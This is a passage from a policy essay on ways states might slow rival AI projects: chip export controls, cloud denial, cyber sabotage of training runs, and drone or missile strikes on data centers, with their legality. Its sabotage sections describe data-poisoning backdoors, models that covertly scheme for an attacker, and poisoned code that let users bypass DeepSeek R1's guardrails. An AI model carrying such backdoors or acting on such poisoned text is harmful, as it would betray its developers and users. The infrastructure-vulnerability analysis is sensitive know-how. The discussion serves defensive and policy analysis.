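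A cloud provider can also refuse service without waiting for an export rule. Unlike a chipmaker, it keeps the machines, so it can close an account during a training run. A customer that has copied its latest checkpoint, a saved version of the partly trained weights, can resume training if it finds another provider.

### How short of compute China is

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%. The data cover only a fraction of the world's clusters, and Chinese owners have become more secretive about theirs. The paper also counts clusters by location, so a data center in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if its customers are Chinese.

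Smuggling adds an uncertain number of chips to China's supply. CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the previous year, with a median estimate of 140,000. If one buyer had obtained 140,000 chips, they would have been enough for a frontier cluster, but smugglers sell to many buyers. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department blacklisted seven Southeast Asian companies, including Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore that allegedly helped supply China with restricted chips.

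High prices in mainland China suggest that smuggled and Chinese chips do not meet buyers' needs. By the end of October 2026, sellers there were asking more than six million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's source. Servers with newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. American controls did not cause all of the increase, which also reflects rapidly growing demand and Beijing's own import limits.

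Chinese production is growing but remains far below demand. Huawei's 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026 compare with the 3.4 million that American companies asked to ship to China over a similar period. These figures may overstate the gap, because Huawei is not China's only chipmaker and some applicants may have asked for more chips than they expected to sell. Even so, the comparison probably understates the shortage of training capacity, because CNA reports that Chinese chips do not yet match all of the H200's capabilities. Beijing seems to agree, since the same article says it was prepared to let companies import limited numbers of H200s for training but wanted them to run their finished models on Chinese chips.

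Chinese developers have complained about the shortage themselves. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Developers may exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weaker model or get the controls relaxed, but they also have a reason to keep quiet about one, because their government prefers to emphasize self-reliance.

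### Why their models are close anyway

Despite this shortage, Chinese models are not far behind. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models (those anyone can download), many of them Chinese, trailed the frontier by about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

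These gaps are smaller than the chip shortage would suggest. Suppose a developer has a fifth of its rival's compute, in line with the national shares above, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. The developer would reach its rival's present level in about 18 months. This calculation is crude because no company uses its whole country's compute for one model, but it shows that Chinese developers must be offsetting much of the shortage in some other way.

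A project that is short of chips can keep up partly by copying. CNAS argues that chip controls left China short of compute and that its developers responded by distilling American models without permission. Developers who are behind can also learn from published research which ideas work, and so skip many of the leader's failed experiments. And they can concentrate scarce chips on one training run, which leaves fewer for research and customers, though a comparison of finished models would not show this.

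The measurements are also limited because a model can do well on a benchmark but less well on tasks nobody tested, and an American company may have a stronger model it has not released.

How long the controls have delayed Chinese developers depends on how good their models would be without the controls, so a four-month gap does not show that denial failed. If Chinese developers with unlimited chips would now be level with the Americans, the controls have delayed them by about four months. If they would be six months ahead, the delay is about ten months. If they would be four months behind anyway, because of some other weakness, the controls have not delayed them.

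The last possibility is the hardest to believe, because companies would not pay triple prices, rent through Southeast Asia and order millions of weaker cards if extra computing power were useless to them. The controls therefore probably slow Chinese developers, though nobody has shown by how much. After four years, they have not stopped any leading Chinese project.

The controls may limit how many copies of a finished model Chinese companies can run more than they delay its completion. Having fewer copies would matter a lot if AGI's importance lay in millions of artificial workers, but little if a single copy could do the damage.

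### Whether denial builds the rival's industry

Critics of export controls say the controls created the industry that will eventually make them useless. In Townhall, the former congressman argues that restrictions gave Chinese companies a reason to develop alternatives, and gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought American chips. The second point is strong, because a new chipmaker improves by selling to demanding customers, whose engineers find faults and write software for its products. Before the controls, China's leading AI companies had little reason to accept an inferior chip.

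Supporters reply that China was building its own chip industry anyway. The Chinese government set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips a goal of its *Made in China 2025* plan in 2015, long before the United States restricted AI chips. More recently, when the United States offered China the H200, a better chip than Huawei's, the Chinese government kept most of them out. Allowing more chip sales to China would not make it depend on American suppliers if its government refused to let the chips in.

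But Beijing may have become so wary partly because the controls showed how easily Washington could cut off supply. China's long-standing plans show that it would have built a chip industry, but not that it would have built one this fast. Both sides could be right if the controls sped up an effort already under way.

The effect also depends on which stage of the supply chain a government restricts. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei more customers, so restricting only chips might help the Chinese industry. A ban on tools and memory makes it harder for Huawei to supply those customers, but restricting only tools would let China stock up on the best foreign chips. The critics' argument is therefore strongest against chip controls combined with weak equipment controls, which the Match Act tries to avoid.

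If Huawei's output kept growing as fast as it did in the past year, the company would take almost three years to reach 3.4 million chips per half-year. By then, demand would probably be higher and foreign chips better, and shortages of tools or memory could slow Huawei before then. But China would still be getting closer to a chip supply that no foreign government could cut off. Denying chips to a state of China's size delays its AI project, and each year of denial probably adds less delay than the one before.

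### Companies without a state behind them

A company or small group cannot build its own chip factories or ban chip imports into its country. It has to buy from a handful of chipmakers or rent from someone who has. Even Anthropic and OpenAI rely on data centers that Amazon and Oracle run for them. If a government ordered Amazon and Oracle to stop providing this service, training there would stop, and the developers would need months or years to find or build comparable capacity.

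Identifying such a customer is easier than tracing chips through smugglers. At two dollars an hour per chip, 10,000 H100s would cost $480,000 a day, and few unknown customers can pay that without attracting questions. The provider would also notice that its customer was using thousands of chips together for weeks. A few large providers could keep such a project from doing a frontier training run as long as they all refused to serve it and no one sold it enough chips to do the run itself.

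Smaller cloud providers make it harder to cut off a project, because one willing provider is enough. A developer that owns its data centers is also harder to stop, since it can keep using its existing chips after new deliveries end. Denying chips and cloud access doesn't stop someone who steals finished weights and needs only a few servers to run them.

Cutting off chips and cloud access fails mainly when a government takes the company's side. The government could supply chips from its own stocks or order the country's cloud providers to keep serving the project. A developer that a few American providers could otherwise have stopped on their own would then have access to a whole country's supply, and outsiders would have to deny chips to the country as well.

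## What cyber sabotage of training runs could achieve

A state that cannot keep chips from a rival can still try to sabotage the rival's training runs. MAIM's supporters prefer cyber sabotage to missiles because it can ruin a training run without killing anyone. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and his co-authors, describes attacks ranging from tampering with training data to shutting down a data center's cooling, and cites Stuxnet as a precedent. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that cyberattacks alone could keep a country from developing AI, since the owner of a sabotaged data center could move its training to another site.

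### What each kind of sabotage would cost

The table gives rough estimates for a developer that saves its work regularly. They are inferences from how developers train models, not measurements.

| Kind of sabotage | Likely loss | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted training data | Days, if the developer can repair the model; a whole run if it finds the damage late and cannot | Data filters, records of where data came from, further training on clean data |
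| Quiet degradation of training | Days to weeks; a whole run if nobody notices until the end | Comparison with smaller runs, tests during training, old checkpoints |
| More frequent hardware faults | Under an hour for each fault, adding up to weeks | Checkpoints, spare machines |
| Deletion of a model | Hours if a backup survives, a whole run if none does | Copies at other sites or offline |
| Disruption of power or cooling | Hours to days; months or years if equipment breaks | Checkpoints, backup power, control systems on isolated networks |

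Checkpoints limit most of these losses. After an interruption, the developer reloads the last saved version and loses only the work done since then, plus the time it takes to restart. If it saves every *c* hours, restarts in *r* hours and suffers a fault every *m* hours, the share of its time that it loses is about

(*c*/2 + *r*) / *m*

because a fault comes, on average, halfway between two saves.

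Meta's Llama 3 training run was interrupted about every three hours without any sabotage. If a similar cluster saves its work every 20 minutes and needs eight minutes to restart, each fault wastes 18 minutes on average, and faults take up 10% of the cluster's time. A saboteur who tripled the number of faults would raise the loss to 30%, and a run planned for 90 days would take about 116. The developer could cut the delay from 26 days to about 13 by saving every ten minutes, ignoring the time that saving takes. Its engineers would also notice the extra faults and look for the cause.

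Deleting a model does lasting damage only if the attacker reaches every copy. Even then, the developer would keep its machines, code and data, and its staff would know which methods had worked. The developer could repeat the run in about the time the first one took.

The closest precedents for an attack on the power supply come from Ukraine. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a CNAS report on AI and cyber conflict, notes that Russian cyberattacks on the Ukrainian grid in 2015 and 2016 left hundreds of thousands of people without electricity. Engineers restored the supply within hours, and a training run could resume from its last checkpoint after an outage of that length. The loss would be far greater if the attackers broke large transformers or cooling equipment, which can take years to replace. China may already have some of the access it would need for such an attack, because American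 intelligence agencies have found its hackers throughout US critical infrastructure.

Companies lose revenue when their services go down, so they already have good reason to guard against outages. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that companies give much less attention to secret changes to a model or its training data. A saboteur might therefore find it easier to corrupt a model than to keep a data center switched off.

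### Whether covert damage would pass unnoticed

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the unpredictability of training helps hide sabotage. Even a run without errors can produce a disappointing model, and its owner may blame the design. OpenAI, for example, admitted that GPT-4.5 had fallen short of the company's expectations, although Withers considers the model consistent with earlier trends. If someone had slightly degraded a run like that one, the poor result alone would not have revealed the sabotage.

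But a developer can limit the loss without detecting the saboteur, as long as it notices that the model is worse than it should be. Throughout training, developers compare the model's errors with forecasts from smaller runs and test checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne consider attacks that make a model less capable "relatively straightforward to detect" in these ways. A developer that notices a shortfall can return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat part of the run on other machines. If the result improves, the developer knows to look for the fault in the original machines or their software.

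The more computation a saboteur wastes, the more likely the owner is to notice. If the saboteur wasted 10% of the computation in a 90-day run, the owner might never notice, but could make up the loss with ten more days of training. Wasting half would force the owner to train for another 90 days, but the owner would almost certainly notice.

Covert degradation could still do more harm than wasting computation. Engineers might spend weeks looking for a mistake they had not made. They might also abandon a good method because a sabotaged experiment made it look bad, and restoring a backup would not correct that error. This is probably the strongest case for covert sabotage, but it depends on the developer having no better method available. When GPT-4.5 disappointed, OpenAI was already making faster progress with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

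Some tampering is much harder to find. Banerjee and Aarne call attacks subversion when they give a model hidden behavior that serves the attacker. For example, a model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, so ordinary tests can miss the backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne think a more sophisticated kind of subversion, in which the model schemes for the attacker without any trigger, is beyond current models but may soon be possible.

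Subversion might let an attacker spy on a rival or weaken its software, but it would not keep the rival from finishing a capable model. It could do more harm if the developer used the compromised model to build the next one. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence corrupting an American coding model in 2028. The developer discovers this nine months later, when nobody can tell safe code from compromised code, and companies have to rewrite years of software. An AI laboratory in that position might have to discard much of its own code, which would set it back further than losing a single run.

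### What the poisoning study found

The best-known experiment on corrupted data is reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents into the training text, meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase.

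A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked on models of every size tested. For the largest models, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data. If that were true, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

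Help Net Security concludes that contaminating a rival's training data is a low-cost method of sabotage. The study supports the claim about cost but does not show that the method would do much damage to a project. The models wrote normally without the trigger phrase, so an attacker who wanted to keep a rival from training a capable model would have failed.

The study also does not show whether the attack would work on a frontier project. Frontier models are far larger than 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for bigger models or more harmful behavior. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In another experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and found that further training on clean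 text gradually weakened the effect.

An attacker also has to get the poisoned documents into the training set, which Anthropic considers harder than writing enough of them. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to act first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. But isolating a data center from the internet would not keep poisoned documents out if the developer copied its training text from public websites.

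Data poisoning has already worked outside the laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users get around the model's safety guardrails. A state could presumably do more than one person working alone, but this attack did not stop DeepSeek from producing a working model.

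### Why secret sabotage is a poor threat

Covert sabotage lowers the risk of retaliation, but it deters nobody, because a developer that blames its own engineers for a failed run will fix what it thinks they did wrong and try again.

The attacker could claim responsibility, publicly or privately. The victim would then search its systems for the intruder and close the way in. A state can test a missile openly and still have a working design, but it would probably lose a secret way into a data center by demonstrating it. The attacker could instead save its best methods for a training run it considered a serious threat. That would make sense in an emergency, but a rival that has never seen the methods has little reason to fear them.

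The delay depends heavily on how quickly the developer learns from each attack. Suppose its training runs take three months, and a saboteur has an 80% chance of spoiling each one. If that chance never changed, the saboteur would spoil four runs on average before one succeeded, delaying the project by a year. If the developer learned enough from each attack to halve the saboteur's chance on the next run, the average would fall to about 1.2 runs, or three and a half months. The saboteur would then have only a 32% chance of causing a six-month delay, the minimum that Delaney counts as a success. These figures assume that the developer discovers each failure only at the end of the run. It would lose less time if it noticed sooner.

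A saboteur could halt the project only by spoiling every run for as long as the owner kept trying. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the feasibility of repeated sabotage as an open question and warns that governments may be too slow to develop the methods they need. Sabotage never produced a halt in the exercises Abecassis described in his MIRI essay.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not think deterrence needs attribution. But if training is as unpredictable as MAIM's supporters say, a developer that expects sabotage may mistake an ordinary failure for it, which could start a dispute with a country that had done nothing.

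American policy could make saboteurs more secretive. *AI Security Priorities* recommends a detailed, mostly classified plan for responding to theft and sabotage, and a short, deliberately less specific public warning. The warning could deter some attacks, but a state that still wanted to sabotage an American project would have more reason to hide its role, making it harder to use the attack as a signal.

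### What more capable AI changes

Cyberattacks played a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although many experts had expected them to be decisive. Withers explains that a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, so it is hard to have one ready when a commander needs it. A saboteur trying to spoil one training run after another would face the same problem. If AI systems did most of the preparation, the saboteur might find a new way in as quickly as the developer closed the old one.

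When Withers wrote in September 2025, AI systems had shown only early signs of being able to carry out a complex attack on their own. They have improved quickly since then, as OpenAI's agents showed by breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026. They would still need to improve further before they could enter an isolated training cluster and degrade a run without being noticed.

Withers expects AI to help both sides but sees several reasons why it might help attackers more. A defender has to protect every way in, while an attacker needs only one. The most powerful AI is expensive to run, so a defender may not be able to afford it for all its systems, but an attacker can concentrate on a single target. Attackers who do not mind collateral damage can also tolerate more errors from their AI. Russia's NotPetya malware, for example, first hit Ukrainian businesses in 2017 and then spread worldwide,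 causing more than $10 billion in damage.

These advantages matter less against a frontier AI project than against most targets. A developer that spends billions of dollars on a cluster can afford to defend it with the best AI available, though its electricity company may not be able to. A state that wants its sabotage to remain limited must also be more careful than the attackers who released NotPetya.

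The leading developer also gets to use its newest model before anyone else. Chinese models trailed the frontier by several months in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, so an American developer could search its own systems for weaknesses with better tools than a saboteur who relied on Chinese models. The United States would also have better tools for attacking a Chinese project than the project would have for defending itself with Chinese models. This complicates MAIM, because the country that is behind has the most reason to sabotage its rival but may have weaker tools. It could narrow the gap by using the leader's publicly available models or stealing a private one.

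### How secure an AI developer should be

The prospect of theft divides MAIM's supporters from people who want AI companies to have the best possible security. RAND has proposed a five-level scale for protecting model weights. Level 3 should stop cybercriminals and disloyal employees, level 4 should stop most operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should stop even their highest-priority operations. Hendrycks thinks it matters more that companies reach level 3 or 4 than level 5.

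Reaching security level 5 would take years, slow American companies down, and conflict with MAIM's advice against hardening. Levels 3 and 4 could largely deal with terrorists and criminals.

Critics object that a network open to saboteurs is usually also open to thieves. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney wrote that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A state that broke into a rival's network would often gain more by copying the weights than by deleting them, because deletion would only delay the rival, while a copy would give the state a finished model. Weak security could therefore spread dangerous AI rather than hold it back. Keeping terrorists out of the original developer's network would then not be enough, because they could steal the model from the thief if the thief's security was poor.

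A developer could guard its model weights closely but leave its power and cooling exposed, so that a rival could stop a training run but not copy the resulting model. However, this would remove most of the covert ways to interfere. A rival that wanted to send a mild warning would have to begin with an open attack on a data center's utilities.

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to help close these gaps. They propose that intelligence agencies test the security of AI developers' infrastructure, and that private firms try to poison frontier models so that developers can learn to stop real attackers. These measures, if they worked, would also make it harder to carry out the covert sabotage that MAIM's milder threats depend on. But Banerjee and Aarne describe all the main defenses, from checking training data to monitoring models in use, as badly underdeveloped, and they doubt that market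 incentives alone will improve them. American projects may therefore remain vulnerable to sabotage for some time, whether or not the US government adopts MAIM.

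## What physical attacks on data centers achieve

Sabotaging a training run delays a developer but usually leaves its machines working. A missile or drone can destroy the machines too. Two wars in 2026 provided the first real evidence of what such strikes do to data centers. Iran struck Amazon's in the Gulf, and Russia and Ukraine struck each other's. In a *Scientific American* article that Interfax-Ukraine (2026) published in Ukrainian, the internet analyst Doug Madory says such strikes first became commonplace in 2026. No attacker said it was trying to stop a frontier AI project, and no nuclear power was fighting another, so these cases are much better evidence about damage and repair than about how a superpower would respond.

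### Iranian strikes in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in late February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged. Amazon attributed the damage to a nearby strike, while *AI Sovereignty* attributes it to debris from a downed drone. Fortune (2026) reported that the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage in some places.

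AWS divides each region into availability zones, each with one or more data centers, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that this arrangement failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. In April, the AWS region in Bahrain lost a second zone and went offline entirely.

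In March, AWS warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). On September 15, it gave up on restoring data that customers had kept only in the Bahrain region, or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The company was replacing equipment in the UAE but gave no completion date. For Bahrain, it promised only an update in early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

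Most customers had resumed work in other regions by then, using backups or data they could still copy. AWS had advised customers in Bahrain to leave after the March damage, and most had done so before the April failure.

The first drone strikes caused only part of the delay. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles later struck the Bahrain data center. Repair crews also had to work where another attack was quite likely. A company would probably rebuild faster in peacetime, so an attacker who wanted an outage this long might have to keep striking.

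### Russian and Ukrainian strikes

Russia attacked at least eight Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications sites in September and early October. The Russian technology site CNews (2026) lists them and repeats, without independent confirmation, the defense ministry's claims that most processed intelligence or carried military traffic. On September 23, a strike destroyed the hosting company MiroHost's data center in Kyiv. The strike affected only about one customer in 20 because MiroHost had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

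Ukraine answered in October with attacks on Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. On October 8, drones started a fire at its data center in Sasovo, and Yandex shut the site down, according to NDTV's *Drone Strike Hits Major Data Centre Owned By Leading Russian AI Company*. The next day, Ukraine partly disabled a second Yandex site, in Kaluga. Yandex could not say whether the equipment there could be salvaged (IBC World News' *Ukraine Strikes Yandex Data Centre in Russia*). A third strike hit Vladimir within days, and on October 14 drones reached a Sberbank data center at Balakovo.

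The Yandex strikes are the closest thing so far to a physical attack on an AI project. The three sites housed all of Yandex's working supercomputers, which train its YandexGPT model, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Sberbank, which develops a rival model, planned to open Russia's biggest supercomputer at Balakovo in 2027. Reuters said the attacks appeared to target Russia's AI ambitions. Politico instead said they were meant to disrupt military planning and communications, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*.

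Neither company has said whether the strikes damaged any supercomputers. Any damaged machines would be hard to replace. Yandex's use Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and Western sanctions force Russian buyers to import such hardware through intermediaries at high prices. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin expects the strikes to set Russian AI back further but to have minimal effect on the global race, because Russia is nowhere near the frontier. Sberbank estimates the lag at up to nine months, while a Kremlin-aligned university puts it at as much as three to five years.

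Two of the Yandex sites were still offline when Politico reported on the strikes. Their customers could not easily move to other data centers in Russia. By November, customers were using nearly 90% of the country's cloud capacity, and Moscow had only about 50 megawatts of unused data center capacity, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions*. The Kaluga site alone can draw 63 megawatts. President Vladimir Putin ordered private data centers to reserve a tenth of their capacity for possible government use, and some companies began moving work to Kazakhstan or Belarus.

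The attacks have continued. On December 2, Russian drones hit a data center in Dnipro that, according to the defense ministry, helped Ukraine's forces process satellite images. CNews had no information about the damage.

### What a strike on a frontier site would destroy

A leading AI data center packs far more value into its floor space than the sites in these wars. *AI Sovereignty* gives early-2026 figures for eleven of them, ten American and one Chinese. These five include the Chinese one:

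| Site | H100-equivalents | Power (megawatts) | Cost (billions of dollars) | Estimated floor area (square meters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic, New Carlisle, Indiana | 472,000 | 751 | 24.0 | 54,000 |
| Meta, New Albany, Ohio | 476,000 | 614 | 19.6 | 55,000 |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville, Georgia | 437,000 | 506 | 13.8 | 50,000 |
| xAI, Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | 281,000 | 279 | 8.9 | 32,000 |
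| Alibaba, Zhangbei, Hebei | 168,000 | 474 | 15.1 | 19,000 |

The Maryland and Sandia researchers estimated the floor areas from the number of chips, so the real buildings may be considerably larger. Tom's Hardware reports in *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* that the Kaluga campus covers 1.4 million square feet, or about 130,000 square meters. New Carlisle draws twelve times as much power as Kaluga and, by the researchers' estimate, has less than half the floor area. If an attack destroyed only 2% of what New Carlisle cost to build, the owner would lose nearly half a billion dollars.

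The capacity is also concentrated, with the four American sites in the table holding 56% of the computing power of all eleven. But the eleven are only a sample of the world's frontier data centers, and destroying the four would remove much less than 56% of American compute.

Amazon's customers recovered quickly because each needed only a small part of Amazon's capacity elsewhere. A developer that used all of New Carlisle would need a similar data center, and those are normally already in use. If the developer had copied its checkpoints to another site, it would lose the machines and the time needed to replace them, but little of its work.

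How long an AI project takes to replace destroyed chips depends on who will sell to it. An American developer could order more from Nvidia and might persuade another company to give up its place in the queue. Russia has to smuggle them in. China is in between because it makes its own. At the rate Huawei shipped AI chips in early 2026, it could replace 100,000 in about a month if its other customers waited, but the replacements would be weaker than Nvidia's best chips.

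Export controls and physical attacks therefore reinforce each other. A strike may delay a country that can buy chips freely by months, while the same strike could delay a country under tight controls for much longer. If the American government tried to slow China this way, it would benefit from years of chip controls, whereas China has no comparable control over what an American developer can buy.

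### Computing halls, power supplies and chip factories

An attacker can stop the chips without hitting them. The replacement times below are rough estimates for a large site in peacetime.

| Target | What the project loses | Time to replace | Who else suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing halls | Chips, and any data without a copy elsewhere | Months, or years if chips are scarce | Other customers in the building |
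| Cooling plant | Use of the chips, which mostly survive | Weeks to a year or more | Few people |
| Substation | Grid power | Weeks with spare transformers, years without | Sometimes neighbors on the same grid |
| Power plant | Power, if the site has no other source | Years | Homes, hospitals and industry across a region |
| Chip factory | Future chips, while existing ones keep running | Years | Everyone who buys its chips |

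A substation is small, stands in the open, and may take as long to rebuild as the hall it serves. Backup generators can cover a short outage, but fuel becomes a problem in a long one. Diesel generators burn about a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so a site that draws 751 megawatts would need about 4.5 million liters a day, or 150 large tanker trucks. The chips would survive, however, and the owner could move them to another site with enough power and cooling. An attack on the substation is therefore less destructive than one on the halls, and easier to recover from if spare transformers or another site are available.

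Hendrycks and colleagues put attacks on data centers and on their power plants on the same rung of the escalation ladder, but attacking a power plant can be much more dangerous for civilians. Sberbank's data center at Balakovo gets its electricity from a nearby nuclear power plant. According to KSL, the October strike damaged neither that plant nor the hydroelectric plant in the area. An attack on the reactors could have endangered people far beyond the data center.

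Destroying a chip factory would slow the project's recovery from attacks on its data centers, but it would not interrupt a training run already under way. If the factory were in Taiwan, the attacker would probably lose its own chip supply as well. Attacking a Chinese factory that supplied only Chinese buyers would avoid that problem, but it would damage an industry Beijing considers essential to the whole economy.

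### Air defense

Data centers are well protected against burglars and power cuts but have very little protection against drones. Operators can put screens around generators and ventilation units, hang nets, and install radar and cameras to detect approaching attacks. But aviation law usually forbids companies to jam or shoot down drones without permission, according to the *Scientific American* article. Some newer drones also use no radio signal that a company could jam. The state therefore has to provide any serious air defense.

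A good defense can still fail against a large attack. If it stops each drone with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* drones gets through is

1 − *q*ⁿ

If 40 drones attack a data center, a defense that stops 95% of drones would let two through on average, and has an 87% chance of letting through at least one. If it stops 99%, that chance falls to 33%. Two drones could hit a transformer or start a fire, but they would probably not destroy a data center the size of New Carlisle, and part of the site at Kaluga survived. Hendrycks and colleagues add that no current defense can protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. China has these missiles, which are unlike Iran's drones.

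Sberbank reported no disruption, and some Russian commentators concluded that it had protected its site better than Yandex had. They may be right, but Martin describes the Sberbank data center as still under construction, so it may have had few running services to disrupt.

Secrecy does little to protect a site this large. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, a data center that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi, and released a map purporting to show its location. The location was not public at the time, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Iran did not carry out the threat.

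The UAE has nevertheless been reconsidering the larger project that includes Stargate. It had planned a single five-gigawatt campus covering 26 square kilometers, but four of Reuters' sources now expect a network of sites across the country. Officials are also considering missile and drone interceptors, blast-resistant concrete, and underground halls, with the most sensitive data kept inside mountains. The first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, is expected to go ahead with some extra protection. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is progressing as planned. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a decision.

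### Burial

Burying a data center would protect its chips from most drones and many missiles. Ukraine is already moving some of its digital infrastructure underground. A frontier AI project would be harder to bury, because it needs far more space, power and cooling than an ordinary data center. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that underground construction can take three to five times as long as standard construction, so a site that would ordinarily take two years could take six to ten. They also estimate that it can raise a project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They give no worked calculation for either estimate, so the figures are best read as informed guesses.

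During those years, a rival could notice the excavation and sabotage it. It could also, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, threaten something else the site's owner values. Hackers and disloyal employees would still be a danger after the site opened.

They also argue that a buried site would be very hard to enlarge if the project later needed ten times as many chips. This objection is weaker than it seems, because if chips keep becoming more efficient at the recent rate, new ones will deliver ten times as much computation from the same power after about five years. The owner could replace the chips without digging another hall, as long as the existing cooling system could handle the new ones. But rivals with sites above ground would have the same chips and could add buildings too.

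A buried data center's remaining weakness is its cooling. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, so a buried site with the power of New Carlisle would have to get rid of about 750 megawatts through towers, pipes or a river. Those outlets, like the incoming power lines, have to reach the surface somewhere, and an attacker who destroyed the outlets would stop the chips without damaging them. An attack on a buried site would therefore cause an outage until the owner repaired the cooling, rather than the loss of the whole cluster, and the attacker would have to strike again after each repair.

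### When a strike is lawful

Two bodies of law apply to an attack on a data center. The UN Charter determines whether a state may use force. International humanitarian law determines what a state may attack once an armed conflict exists, whichever side started it.

The UN Charter permits force against another state only with Security Council authorization or in self-defense against an armed attack. Many governments also accept force against an imminent attack, and some interpret "imminent" to include the last good opportunity to prevent one. Even under that interpretation, a state that bombed a training run would need strong evidence that its rival meant to attack with the resulting system and that no milder measure would prevent the attack. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

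Self-defense is an even weaker justification when the danger is losing control of an AI, because the project's owner may not intend to attack anyone. A state could say it had no other way to prevent a catastrophe, but most lawyers do not accept necessity as a separate justification for using force against another country.

Ukraine has been defending itself against an invasion since 2022, so its right to use force against Russia is not the main dispute. Iran could claim self-defense against the United States and Israel, but in 2026 its drones hit data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. To justify those strikes as self-defense, Iran would have to show that the two countries had taken part in the attacks on it, for instance by letting American forces launch attacks from their territory.

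Once fighting has begun, a data center is a civilian object unless it becomes a military objective. According to Kubo Mačák, an expert on humanitarian law whom UA.News cites from Politico, it must make an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction must offer a definite military advantage. Storing military intelligence or running military AI could meet the first condition. Hosting propaganda accounts would not, so President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's suggestion that the Yandex strikes had reduced bot activity would not legally justify them, even if accurate.

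A data center that serves both an army and civilians can meet both conditions. The attacker must still take precautions and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Deaths and wrecked buildings clearly count as harm, but lawyers disagree about whether lost data or a week without electronic payments does. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, told Politico that the Yandex strikes probably violated humanitarian law.

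Some of the facts needed to judge these attacks are missing. The Sasovo data center is on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defense industry, and The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* could not establish whether Ukraine was aiming at the plant, the data center or both. If Ukraine was aiming at the plant, the damage to the data center would count as incidental harm. If it was aiming at the data center, it would need evidence of what Russia's forces were doing there. Russia would need the same kind of evidence for each Ukrainian site it struck, as would Iran for each Amazon site. A contract between Amazon and the US military would not make every Amazon building a military objective.

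Nuclear power stations have additional protection under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It forbids most attacks on them that could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses, even when the station is a military objective. China has joined the protocol, but the United States has not. The rule matters for any plan to cut off an AI project's electricity, because the project's main supplier may be a nuclear station.

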